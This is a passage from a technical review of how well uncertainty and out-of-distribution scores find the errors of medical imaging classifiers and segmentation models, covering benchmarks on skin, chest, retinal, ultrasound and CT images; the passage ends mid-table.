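Some of the nine methods were introduced partly to improve calibration. Bernhardt and colleagues used their simulation of two imaginary classifiers, which is simple enough to work through by hand, to explain why better calibration does not necessarily help to find errors.

They drew 10,000 numbers x uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and made each prediction correct with probability x. Model 1's confidence in each prediction is x. Model 2 makes the same predictions with confidence 0.9 + 0.1x. The calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Model 1's calibration error is 0.02, due to chance alone. Model 2's is 0.45, because its average confidence is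 0.95 but only half of its predictions are correct.

The failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher x than a random wrong one. Correct predictions become more common as x rises, with density 2x, while wrong ones have density 2(1 − x). The share of wrong predictions below a given x is therefore 2x − x², and the AUROC is

∫₀¹ 2x(2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

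The simulation gave 0.82 for both models.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful confidence ranking. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every image and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its failure AUROC is 0.5.

Calibration still matters if clinicians read the confidence score, or if a hospital sets a threshold by treating the score as the probability that a prediction is correct. A rule that accepts Model 2's predictions at 95% confidence or more would accept those with x of at least 0.5, and a quarter of them would be wrong. The hospital could avoid this by using labeled cases to choose the threshold. It could also recalibrate the model with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. Bernhardt and colleagues state that this scaling cannot affect failure detection, which is strictly true only with two classes. With more classes,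 it can change how some images rank by confidence.

### Four tasks with added shifts

Bungert and colleagues built their tests from public datasets. For dermoscopy (magnified photographs of skin lesions), they combined four collections and withheld images from either Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York or Hospital Clínic in Barcelona to represent a new site. A separate test withheld two lesion types, actinic keratosis and benign keratosis-like lesions. For cell microscopy, they withheld 10 of 51 experimental batches. For lung CT, they withheld nodules with spiky edges or with low texture ratings. The "malignant" label in the CT task comes from the average rating of four readers, so some errors may be disagreements with the readers about ambiguous nodules.

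The table gives part of the results. The last column is a score that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018 for OOD detection. The classifier learns to output this score as a measure of its own confidence.

| AURC in percent (lower is better) | Softmax | Softmax with Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, new sites | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
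| Dermoscopy, no shift | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.801 |
| Dermoscopy, new sites | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.882 |
| Dermoscopy, unseen lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Lung CT, no shift | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.99 |
| Lung CT, unseen nodule types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

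No score from the literature beat softmax across the whole range of failures. Softmax averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs came closest. Counting the corruption tests, it was better than plain softmax in eight of 13 comparisons, equal in four and worse in one. The four ties are the dermoscopy results, which agree to three digits, so dropout probably had almost no effect on the dermoscopy network.

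The DeVries and Taylor score had a lower AURC than softmax on three of the four tasks without shift. Under shift, it had a higher AURC than softmax in seven of nine comparisons, even though the method was designed for OOD detection. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, since the method changes how the network learns.

Softmax's 49.3% on unseen lesion types means that about half of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, averaged over all coverage levels. The task has only two answers, so an accepted diagnosis was about as reliable as a coin toss. If the safeguard accepted 800 of 1,000 such lesions and the error rate at that threshold equaled the average, about 394 patients would get a wrong diagnosis without any warning. Without shift, the average is about one error in 184 accepted cases.

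AURC alone doesn't show what went wrong. A score that ranks cases at random has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, so 49.3% could mean that the classifier misclassified about half of the lesions and the score ranked them no better than chance. It could also mean that the classifier made fewer errors but with especially high confidence. The low figure of 0.544% could still hide missed melanomas. If most lesions in a test set are benign, a classifier can be right most of the time by answering "benign", and AURC counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm.

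The dermoscopy results also show that the outlier label is a poor guide to errors. Images from a new center and images of an unseen lesion type both count as shifted, but the average error among accepted cases was about 0.8% for the new center and 49% for the unseen lesion type.

### Tracing the silent failures

Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores was reliable enough for clinical use, and they built a tool called SF-Visuals to find out why. It compresses the network's features for each image to three dimensions and plots the image as a point, so that images with similar features lie close together. A researcher can color the points by diagnosis, hospital or type of error and click on one to see the image. The tool also groups the points into clusters, shows a typical image from each, and lists the errors with the highest confidence.

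With Memorial Sloan Kettering as the new site, some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and in those respects looked like benign ones. The classifier called them benign, and ConfidNet gave those answers high confidence. On the withheld lesion types, the classifier made the opposite error. Benign lesions with rough skin and irregular shapes resembled the malignant lesions in the training data, and the classifier called them malignant.

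Image corruption could cause the same confusion. For example, brightening a photograph made the skin of a malignant lesion look smoother, like that of a benign one. Silent failures also occurred in the familiar data, without any shift. One malignant lesion lay so far inside the benign group that Bungert and colleagues suspected it was either a rare subtype or mislabeled.

Most of the silent failures in the Memorial Sloan Kettering plot were near the border between the two diagnoses, where a good confidence score would have been low. A better score could in principle catch these. A malignant lesion deep among the benign ones is harder to catch, because nothing in its features indicates a problem.

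These explanations are plausible, but they rest on selected examples. Reducing many features to three dimensions distorts distances, and Bungert and colleagues don't count how many failures each cause explains. For the chest radiographs, they used the tool to show that images from the new site were blurrier, but acknowledged that they could not say more about specific diseases without a clinical expert.

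Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) later measured a similar pattern in a larger study, *CANDOR*, without compressing the features. They examined 22 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. For each image with a finding, they checked whether its five nearest neighbors without the finding were more similar to it than its five nearest neighbors with the finding. They compared only images taken in the same way, and drew equal numbers with and without the finding. On chest radiographs, simple classifiers trained on the features missed 30.1% of the positive images that were more similar to negative ones, compared with 16.5% of the other positive images. The check requires the true label, so it can't serve as a safeguard. The combinations of classifiers they tried missed about as many of the positive images that resembled negative ones as a single classifier did,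 unless they also flagged most of the negative images.

### Scores that help at one site and hurt at another

Some results reversed from one test to another, which the averages in the table don't show. The DeVries and Taylor score was the best of all when Memorial Sloan Kettering was the new site, but it fell behind when Barcelona was. On chest radiographs, Monte Carlo dropout made the results worse when Bungert and colleagues darkened the images and better when they brightened them. One variant of Deep Gamblers was the best score for spiky lung nodules and for changes in brightness, but the worst for noise. A hospital group that tested a score at one outside hospital would therefore have only weak evidence that it would work at another.

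Chapagai and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they combined scores. They trained an error detector at the NIH on the classifier's confidence and on how strongly its saliency maps concentrated on the chest. For their first network, more concentrated maps at the NIH went with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to associate concentration with error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors, and adding the saliency measure worsened the AURC from 41.5% to 42.7%. Across both networks and all three sites, the data ruled out a gain in failure AUROC of more than 0.011 from adding saliency to a detector trained at the NIH. Confidence alone had a modest but more stable failure AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 for flagged findings.

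### How far the two benchmarks go

Together, the benchmarks show that a method's good record in OOD detection or calibration is no evidence that its score will find a medical classifier's errors. They don't show that detecting errors and detecting distribution shift are conflicting goals. Bernhardt and colleagues took their methods' OOD and calibration records from earlier papers, mostly on everyday images, and did not measure OOD detection on the medical datasets. Neither benchmark includes the Mahalanobis score. A stricter test would measure both OOD detection and error detection on the same medical images.

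*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) mentions that an OOD score may misidentify a difficult familiar image as an outlier. This mistake lowers the OOD AUROC but could raise the failure AUROC, because the classifier often gets difficult images wrong.

The evidence has other gaps. Half of the datasets in the 2022 benchmark consist of 28-by-28-pixel images, too small for a radiologist to see much. The breast ultrasound test set has only about 156 images, and a classifier with 74% accuracy makes about 40 errors on them, too few to tell similar scores apart. The 2023 benchmark includes only two new sites for skin lesions and two for chest radiographs, and its results are averages over three training runs. Both studies used convolutional networks designed between about 2015 and 2019. Many developers now start from a foundation model,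 a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and recent studies have tested whether foundation models make errors easier to find.

### Retinal foundation models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration (AMD). They trained a small classifier on top of each of two transformers, DINOv2 and RETFound-Green, which they kept fixed. DINOv2 was pretrained on everyday images and RETFound-Green on retinal photographs. A third version used DINOv2 with a training method meant to improve calibration.

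Again, no score was best throughout. One alternative to softmax was test-time augmentation, which runs slightly altered copies of an image through the network, averages the predictions and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. With DINOv2, it lowered the AURC for AMD from 12.6% to 5.2%. At a 5% error rate among accepted cases, the system could accept 57.3% of all cases instead of 4.7%. For diabetic retinopathy, the same method raised the AURC from 16.7% to 18.4%. No combination of network and score let the system accept more than 6% of diabetic retinopathy cases at a 5% error rate, so nearly every patient would still need a human reader.

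The gains for AMD may not come mainly from better error detection. With RETFound-Green, test-time augmentation lowered the AURC from 16.2% to 7.2% even though the network became worse at distinguishing eyes with the disease from those without it (AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.810). Averaging the network's outputs for the altered copies of an image also changes the predictions, and probably moved many images to the correct side of the cut-off.

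Other work treats unstable predictions as a warning sign. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models missed more findings on images where small alterations had a large effect, even when confidence was high. But Chapagai and colleagues found little benefit when they compared predictions for each radiograph and its mirror image. Agreement between the two predictions was a better error signal than confidence was in only one of six combinations of network and site, and by less than 0.01.

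Disagreement within an ensemble did worse than softmax for all three diseases and all three versions of the network. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems, because the five members shared the same fixed features and differed only in the small classifier on top. The special training method also increased the calibration error for every disease, although it was meant to reduce it. Calibration was again a poor guide to ranking. For diabetic retinopathy with RETFound-Green, test-time augmentation left the calibration error almost unchanged (0.050 against 0.052), while the AURC worsened from 15.3% to 23.6%.

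### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gives a text answer to a written question about an image. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. The models included two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. They answered between 34% and 47% of the questions correctly. Stronger general models have appeared since, so these accuracies may be out of date.

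Fazla and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores. One was the probability that the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer, which is closely related to softmax confidence. This score was among the best at ranking errors for 11 of the 12 models, and it needs only one answer, while several of the others compare ten. But the best score for each model had a failure AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.72, and for the two MedGemma models it was 0.58 and 0.56. The letter probability was also badly calibrated for both MedGemma models, with calibration errors above 0.5.

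Error detection tended to be weakest where a model made the most errors. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its errors there were the easiest to detect. On microscope slides of tissue and endoscopy images, its accuracy was 32% to 34%, and no score had a failure AUROC much above 0.60. This pattern was common but not universal across the models.

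In another test, Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". This resembles a new-class shift, except that the model can choose an option indicating that the right diagnosis is missing. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, while average uncertainty rarely rose and sometimes fell. A safeguard with a fixed threshold would have accepted many of the new errors. However, correct answers with higher original uncertainty were more likely to become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter probability predicted these reversals with an AUROC of 0.65.

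*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) examined the confidence that vision-language models state in words or numbers when they answer questions about brain MRI. The models almost never declined to answer. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate overall, but it stated the highest confidence when it was wrong. The general-purpose models distinguished brain images from other images with a balanced accuracy above 90%, so they would have caught most scans of the wrong body part. All the models performed near chance on questions about left and right.

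## Two experiments in which better shift detectors were worse at finding errors

Two experiments each measured shift detection and failure detection on the same set of medical images. One used images with rulers and annotations in them, and the other used ultrasound scans from new sites. In both, the scores that were better at detecting unfamiliar images were usually worse at finding the classifier's errors.

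### Rulers on skin photographs, annotations on ultrasound scans

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) studied artifacts, which are objects or marks in an image that are not part of the patient's body. They sorted two public datasets by hand. In D7P, a set of skin photographs, 250 images show a ruler and 1,403 do not. In BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images, 228 have annotations and 552 do not.

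They trained classifiers on 90% of the images without artifacts, kept the other 10% as familiar test images, and used the images with artifacts as outliers. The skin classifier labels a lesion as a nevus (a mole) or not, and the ultrasound classifier classifies images as normal, benign or malignant. A ruler or an annotation doesn't change the correct label, so this is covariate shift.

Anthony and Kamnitsas trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, five times each and compared 16 scores. Twelve were confidence-based, meaning they use the network's output layer, as softmax confidence does. The other four were feature-based, meaning they use only earlier layers. One was a version of the Mahalanobis score that computes a separate mean and covariance for each diagnosis and takes the distance to the nearest mean.

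| Test | OOD AUROC, softmax | OOD AUROC, Mahalanobis | Failure AUROC, softmax | Failure AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Softmax confidence was close to chance at detecting artifacts, and the Mahalanobis score was much better. Softmax was better at finding errors in all four tests, though it still wasn't a good error detector. The difference was large on breast ultrasound, where the Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing, but only 0.019 on skin images with ResNet18.

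The test sets were small, with only about 55 familiar ultrasound images and 140 familiar skin photographs. Only 3% of the annotated ultrasound images are normal, compared with 23% of those without annotations, so a score could have detected some of the annotated images because they show a lesion, not because they are annotated. The skin data do not have this problem, because about 59% of the lesions are nevi whether or not the photograph includes a ruler.

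DICE, a confidence-based score that ignores the less important connections to the output layer, was an exception to the trade-off. It beat softmax at both goals in three of the four tests. On skin with ResNet18, its OOD AUROC was 0.685 and its failure AUROC was 0.678, the highest of all 16 scores in that test. Anthony and Kamnitsas had tuned DICE on the outliers, so its results are an upper bound, but they suggest that a score can improve at detecting artifacts without getting worse at finding errors.

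### How an artifact can raise softmax confidence

People who use softmax confidence to detect outliers assume that a strange image makes the classifier less certain. But softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw outputs for the different classes. An artifact lowers it only by narrowing the gap between the leading class and the others, and it can just as well widen that gap:

1. During training, the network learns that certain patterns, such as dark patches or sharp edges, are more common with one diagnosis.
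2. An artifact that was absent from the training data happens to contain a similar pattern.
3. The pattern activates the same features and increases the raw output for that diagnosis.
4. If this diagnosis was already in the lead, confidence rises. If another was in the lead, the answer may change, and the new answer can also have high confidence.

Anthony and Kamnitsas give two examples from the skin data in which the classifier was about as confident on an image with a ruler as on familiar images. In one, it classified the image correctly with the ruler and incorrectly without it, and in the other the reverse happened.

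They also mention a mathematical result that ReLU networks, a common type of network that sets negative internal values to zero, can assign very high confidence to inputs far from the training data. However, the proof scales up an input without limit, while the pixels of a photograph have a maximum value, so the resemblance to learned patterns probably better explains the high confidence on rulers.

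### Why distance finds the ruler but not the error

A hypothetical classifier with two features shows how the scores differ. The first feature separates two equally common diagnoses, averaging 2 for one and −2 for the other. The second describes the general appearance of the image and averages 0 for both. Within each diagnosis, the features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier uses only the first feature, x, and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)).

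A ruler raises the second feature to 5 and may also change the first. In the last row of the table, the correct diagnosis is the one whose first feature averages 2. Without the ruler, the first feature would be 1, and the classifier would be right with a confidence of 0.98. The ruler lowers this feature to −1.5, so the classifier is wrong with a confidence of 0.998.

| Image | Features | Softmax confidence | Ordinary images with lower confidence | Distance to nearest mean | Ordinary images with greater distance |
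|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clear | 2, 0 | 0.9997 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Ordinary, borderline | 0.1, 0 | 0.60 | 1% | 1.9 | 15% |
| Ruler, answer unchanged | 2, 5 | 0.9997 | 50% | 5.0 | Under 0.001% |
| Ruler, answer now wrong | −1.5, 5 | 0.998 | 31% | 5.0 | Under 0.001% |

The percentages show how many ordinary images a safeguard would have to refer before referring each case. Using softmax, it would refer the borderline image, which has a 40% chance of being wrong, after referring 1% of ordinary images. Using distance, it would have to refer 15% first. Softmax is the worse score for the wrong answer caused by the ruler, because 31% of ordinary images have lower confidence. Using distance, the safeguard would refer this image almost immediately, but it would also refer the correctly classified image with a ruler, because distance does not distinguish between the two.

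Real networks have many more features, which makes distance even less sensitive to the border between diagnoses. With 64 independent features, the squared distance of ordinary images averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. Moving an image from the center of its diagnosis to the border adds only 4. Variation in features unrelated to the diagnosis easily hides a change that small.

The choice of layer may also have contributed to the Mahalanobis results. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the distance in an early layer, where features represent simple patterns such as lines. These features are useful for finding a ruler but are little help in determining whether a lesion is a nevus. They state that distances computed in other layers were also a poor guide to errors, but don't show those results.

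### What happened when the artifact was removed

For each of the 478 images with an artifact, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a copy without it. They outlined the artifact, replaced it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They avoided generative models because these might have added a new artifact or changed the correct diagnosis. They could then compare the classifier's predictions on the two versions to identify those that were right or wrong only because of the artifact.

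They then set a threshold for each score at the 75th percentile of its values on familiar images and discarded the predictions below it. With softmax confidence, the remaining predictions were more accurate, but the proportion of images with artifacts hardly changed. Among the accepted images with artifacts, a larger share of answers were right only because of the artifact. The Mahalanobis score removed more of the images with artifacts, but the remaining predictions were sometimes less accurate than with no safeguard, even on familiar images.

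Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that failure AUROC may be too simple a measure, because it counts a lucky answer as a success. Suppose a ruler in the photograph made the classifier always answer "nevus". The failure label would count its answer as correct for the 148 of 250 photographs with rulers that show nevi. At another clinic, where doctors mostly place rulers next to lesions that are not nevi, the same classifier would usually be wrong on photographs with rulers.

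This is a good reason to distrust a failure AUROC measured at only one clinic, but it doesn't justify replacing the failure label when judging how the safeguard worked there, since those 148 patients received the right answer. The comparison with edited copies is also imperfect, because smoothing a patch of skin might itself change the classifier's answer.

They recommend combining the two kinds of score. They tested this by discarding predictions with a poor Mahalanobis score and then those with low softmax confidence. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and artifacts influenced fewer of them. But the combination also discarded more predictions than either score alone. For example, two independent filters that each discard 25% of predictions on familiar images would together discard about 44%.

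Referring more cases lowers the error rate with any useful score, so a fair test would compare the combination with a softmax threshold strict enough to refer as many cases. Anthony and Kamnitsas don't report that comparison. Their data support using both scores to remove predictions that depend on an artifact, but don't show that the combination catches more errors for the same number of referrals. The same question applies to later methods that merge the scores into one ranking.

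### Which artifacts feature-based scores detect

The Mahalanobis score detects some artifacts better than others. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) found that the best layer for computing the distance depends on the artifact. They added gray squares or white rings to chest radiographs, and detection of the two shapes peaked at different depths of the network. The last hidden layer, a common choice in earlier research, performed poorly.

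They found the same with real differences between patients. They trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs on radiographs without medical devices, and used radiographs with pacemakers as outliers. With ResNet18, the Mahalanobis score had an OOD AUROC of 0.571 in the last hidden layer and 0.751 in the best layer, compared with 0.584 for softmax. In another test, they trained on radiographs of men and used those of women as outliers. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.556 in the last hidden layer and 0.722 in the best layer, which was a different layer from the best one in the pacemaker test.

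A hospital cannot choose the best layer for an artifact it has not yet encountered. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. This reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% across the pacemaker and sex tests, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of distances. They tuned the detectors' thresholds on these same kinds of outliers, so performance on an unexpected artifact could be lower.

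Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that an artifact's color also affects detection. Most of the 40 detection methods they compared were better at detecting an artifact when its color resembled that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. For a skin classifier, that part is the lesion, which is usually reddish brown.

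With ResNet18, the Mahalanobis score had an OOD AUROC of 0.770 for red ink on the skin and 0.636 for green, purple and black ink. Across the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colors for feature-based scores and 1.5 points for confidence-based scores.

Anthony and colleagues propose an explanation based on the scaling in the Mahalanobis formula, which gives little weight to features that vary a lot in the training data. They found that differences in artifact color mostly changed such features. An obvious color difference can therefore add less to the distance than a subtle change in a feature that varies little.

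To test this explanation, they removed the five feature directions that best distinguished similar from dissimilar colors. This reduced the gap for several feature-based scores, but not all. Varying the colors of the training images had inconsistent effects, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

The evidence on ink is thin, because only 22 images had red ink alone. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best layer separately for each type of artifact, and in some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. They found the same pattern in larger sets of images showing color charts, but the difference was small (0.967 against 0.954 for the Mahalanobis score). The pattern remained when they digitally recolored the charts, so other differences between the images don't fully explain it.

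They also tested brightness on chest radiographs. When the heart was bright in the training images, as it normally is, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in the training images, the score detected dark squares better.

These results show that feature-based scores are not always better than softmax at detecting artifacts. For the green, purple and black ink, softmax had an OOD AUROC of 0.687 with ResNet18, higher than the Mahalanobis score's 0.636. Softmax also did better with VGG16, and the two were nearly equal with a vision transformer. Ink of these colors must often have lowered the classifier's confidence, so the rise in confidence that Anthony and Kamnitsas saw with rulers does not happen with every artifact.

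An artifact that is hard to detect can still lower a classifier's accuracy. The skin classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower with black ink. Across four ink colors, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink was only 0.39. Four colors provide only weak evidence, but they give no reason to assume that the easiest artifacts to detect cause the most errors.

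### Fetal ultrasound and the 160 models

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a classifier trained for another task might make a better shift detector, instead of comparing scores from one classifier.

The clinical task was to identify the anatomical plane, which is the standard cross-section shown in an ultrasound image of a fetus. The options were abdomen, brain, femur and thorax. Wong and colleagues trained classifiers for this task on a private dataset called SONAI, which has 8,963 images of these planes. On the same images, they trained classifiers for three other tasks:

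- Identify which of three scanner models produced the image.
- Identify the type of image, such as an ordinary grayscale scan or color Doppler, which shows blood flow.
- Assign the mother to one of four groups by body mass index (BMI).

They combined each of the four tasks with eight uncertainty methods and trained every combination five times from different random starting points, for a total of 160 models. The simplest method used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and a second adjusted those probabilities first with temperature scaling. Two methods trained an extra output, one to predict the classifier's loss (the quantity minimized in training) and the other to predict its chance of being wrong. Two more measured how densely the training images surround a new image in feature space. The last two were Monte Carlo dropout and a small ensemble.

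The outliers came from two public datasets of the same four planes. BCNatal has images from another site with similarly advanced scanners, while the African dataset comes from clinics with fewer resources and less advanced scanners. The plane classifiers were less accurate on BCNatal and even less accurate on the African images.

For almost every uncertainty method, the models trained to recognize the scanner were best at distinguishing both outside datasets from SONAI. The plane classifier, which most developers would use for this purpose, was almost never best. Wong and colleagues suggest that learning to tell scanners apart makes a network sensitive to texture and noise, which also change with image quality.

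When the outliers were SONAI images of other planes, however, uncertainty from the plane classifier was by far the best. This is a new-class shift, so every outlier is also an error. For other planes from BCNatal, the scanner models were slightly better. Some of those images came from different ultrasound probes or followed different imaging protocols, which may have made them easier for a scanner model to distinguish.

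### Using the scanner model to decide when to abstain

Wong and colleagues then used the uncertainty from each model to decide when the plane classifier should withhold its answer. They measured performance with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC), which averages the accuracy of the accepted predictions over all coverage levels. A higher AUAC is better, and it equals one minus the AURC when both use the same coverage levels.

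On both BCNatal and the African images, the AUAC was generally higher with uncertainty from the plane models than with uncertainty from the scanner models. The scanner models, which detected shift better, were therefore worse at indicating when the plane classifier should abstain. Wong and colleagues plot the AUAC values but don't report the numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

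The reason is similar to the one for the Mahalanobis score, but the scanner model is even further removed from the classifier's errors. The Mahalanobis score uses features from the classifier whose errors it is supposed to find, while the scanner model is a separate network that was never trained to identify planes. It can be uncertain about a clear image of the brain from an unknown scanner even though the plane is obvious, and confident about a badly angled image of the femur from a familiar scanner even though the plane is hard to identify.

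In a published review, one reviewer of Wong and colleagues' paper called this result expected, since a classifier's own uncertainty should be a better guide to its errors than another classifier's. Wong and colleagues replied that researchers routinely use OOD detection to validate uncertainty methods, although the usual purpose of these methods in medicine is to avoid wrong predictions. The mechanism is not surprising, but the experiment is still a useful warning against choosing a model for referral by its OOD AUROC.

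The experiment mainly compares training tasks, so it doesn't show that the two goals conflict within a single classifier. The paper does not analyze whether the uncertainty method that made the plane classifier best at detecting outside images also made it worst at abstaining.

The scanner models were also at a disadvantage because Wong and colleagues tested abstention on BCNatal and on the African dataset separately. Recognizing an outside image could not help in either test, as at the new hospital in FD-Shifts. It could help, as in the earlier example with 1,000 radiographs, if familiar and outside images arrived together and the plane classifier made many more errors on the outside ones. A hospital that receives such a mixture would need to test the models on that mixture.

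### Matching the score to its purpose

Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on its use. A system that monitors data for changes and signals when to retrain the model should use the score that is best at OOD detection, while one that refers uncertain cases to clinicians should use the score with the best abstention results.

The advice on referral follows fairly directly from the data, because AUAC measures the accuracy of the predictions that a referral system would accept. But the advice rests on one clinical task and two outside datasets. AUAC also averages over all coverage levels, so a hospital that can review only 10% of its cases would still need to compare the scores at 90% coverage.

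The advice on monitoring has less support. Wong and colleagues measured how well each score identified individual outside images, while a monitoring system usually looks for a change across many images. They also didn't test whether an alarm would have meant that retraining was needed. The African images were easier to detect than the BCNatal images and harder for the plane classifier, which fits the recommendation, but two datasets are too few to establish a general relationship. The scanner models were much worse than the plane models at detecting other planes within SONAI, so a hospital that relied on them alone could miss a change in which parts of the fetus its staff scanned.

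## Grading segmentation safeguards by the errors they prevent

A segmentation model's outline of an organ or tumor is usually partly right, so researchers grading a safeguard have to decide how much weight to give each imperfect outline. With a classifier, they can count the errors the safeguard catches, because each answer is either right or wrong.

### Failure as a matter of degree

A common measure of an outline's risk is 1 minus its Dice score. Suppose a radiologist and a model each mark 1,000 voxels (the small blocks that make up a 3D scan) as tumor. If they agree on 900 of them, the Dice score is 0.90 and the risk is 0.10. If they agree on only 500, the risk is 0.50.

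The alternative is to choose a cut-off Dice score and call every outline below it a failure. With a cut-off of 0.80, an outline scoring 0.79 fails and one scoring 0.81 passes, although they are almost equally good, while outlines scoring 0.79 and 0.05 count as equally bad. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, accept a cut-off if the application has a natural one. Many datasets have no natural cut-off, for instance because nobody has measured how much human readers' outlines differ.

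The Dice score does not directly measure harm, and it penalizes the same boundary error more heavily in small structures. An outline that is 1 mm too large on every side scores 0.73 for a spherical nodule 10 mm across but 0.97 for a spherical organ 100 mm across, although the error might matter equally to a radiotherapist in both cases.

Two research groups have used this graded risk to test segmentation safeguards. One still tested shift detection but gave more weight to the unfamiliar scans that the model outlines badly, while the other tested failure detection directly.

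### Expected Performance Drop

*Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) points out that some unfamiliar scans harm segmentation more than others. A slightly noisy scan may look different from the training data, yet the model may still segment it well. AUROC penalizes a detector equally for missing that scan and for missing one on which the model fails completely.

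Their metric, Expected Performance Drop (EPD), measures how much quality the model loses on the unfamiliar scans that a detector lets through. The calculation has three steps:

1. Set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar test scans, on the assumption that outliers are rare in practice and most ordinary scans should pass.
2. For each unfamiliar scan that the detector accepts, subtract the model's score on that scan from its average score on familiar scans. For each scan that the detector flags, record a loss of zero.
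3. Average these values over all unfamiliar scans, including the flagged ones.

As a formula,

EPD = mean over unfamiliar scans of (S₀ − S) × A

where S₀ is the average score on familiar scans, S is the score on the unfamiliar scan, and A is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it flags it. Lower is better. The score can be Dice or any other measure of segmentation quality.

In a small hypothetical example, the model's average Dice score on familiar scans is 0.90, and two detectors examine five unfamiliar scans.

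| Unfamiliar scan | Dice score | Loss against 0.90 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.02 | Flags | Accepts |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | Flags | Accepts |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Flags | Accepts |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Accepts | Flags |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Accepts | Flags |
| EPD | | 0.27 with no detector | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Detector A finds three of the five unfamiliar scans and detector B finds two, so A is the better shift detector at this threshold. But the three scans A finds are harmless, and it barely reduces the loss compared with having no detector, while B removes nearly all of it.

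One weakness of EPD is that it doesn't count the work of reviewing flagged scans. In the example, a detector that flags all five scans has an EPD of 0, slightly better than B, even though it sends three good outlines to a radiologist. The 95% rule limits how many familiar scans a detector can flag, but not how many unfamiliar ones. A perfect shift detector therefore always scores 0, and another detector can beat it only by accepting unfamiliar scans that the model outlines better than the average familiar scan.

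### How hard the unfamiliar scans were to find

The test scans come mainly from a companion study by Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). They trained one model to outline lung nodules on chest CT and another to outline vestibular schwannomas, tumors of a nerve near the inner ear, on brain MRI. They then collected scans of other diseases, of other body parts and from other scanners, and added artificial damage to familiar scans.

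The study's main measure was the share of unfamiliar scans that a detector lets through when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would let through 95%. The best general-purpose method let through 59% on average, and the best existing method designed for segmentation let through 31%. The segmentation method, called SVD in the study, summarizes the network's features and measures the distance to the nearest training scan.

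A much simpler method, which uses no neural network, did better still. It counts how many voxels have each brightness and compares this histogram with those of the training scans. It let through 25% on average, so many of the shifts must have involved simple changes in brightness.

The study also reports Dice scores, so readers can compare how easy each shift was to detect with how much it reduced segmentation accuracy.

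| Unfamiliar scans | Average Dice, familiar | Average Dice, unfamiliar | Share that the best detector let through |
|---|---|---|---|
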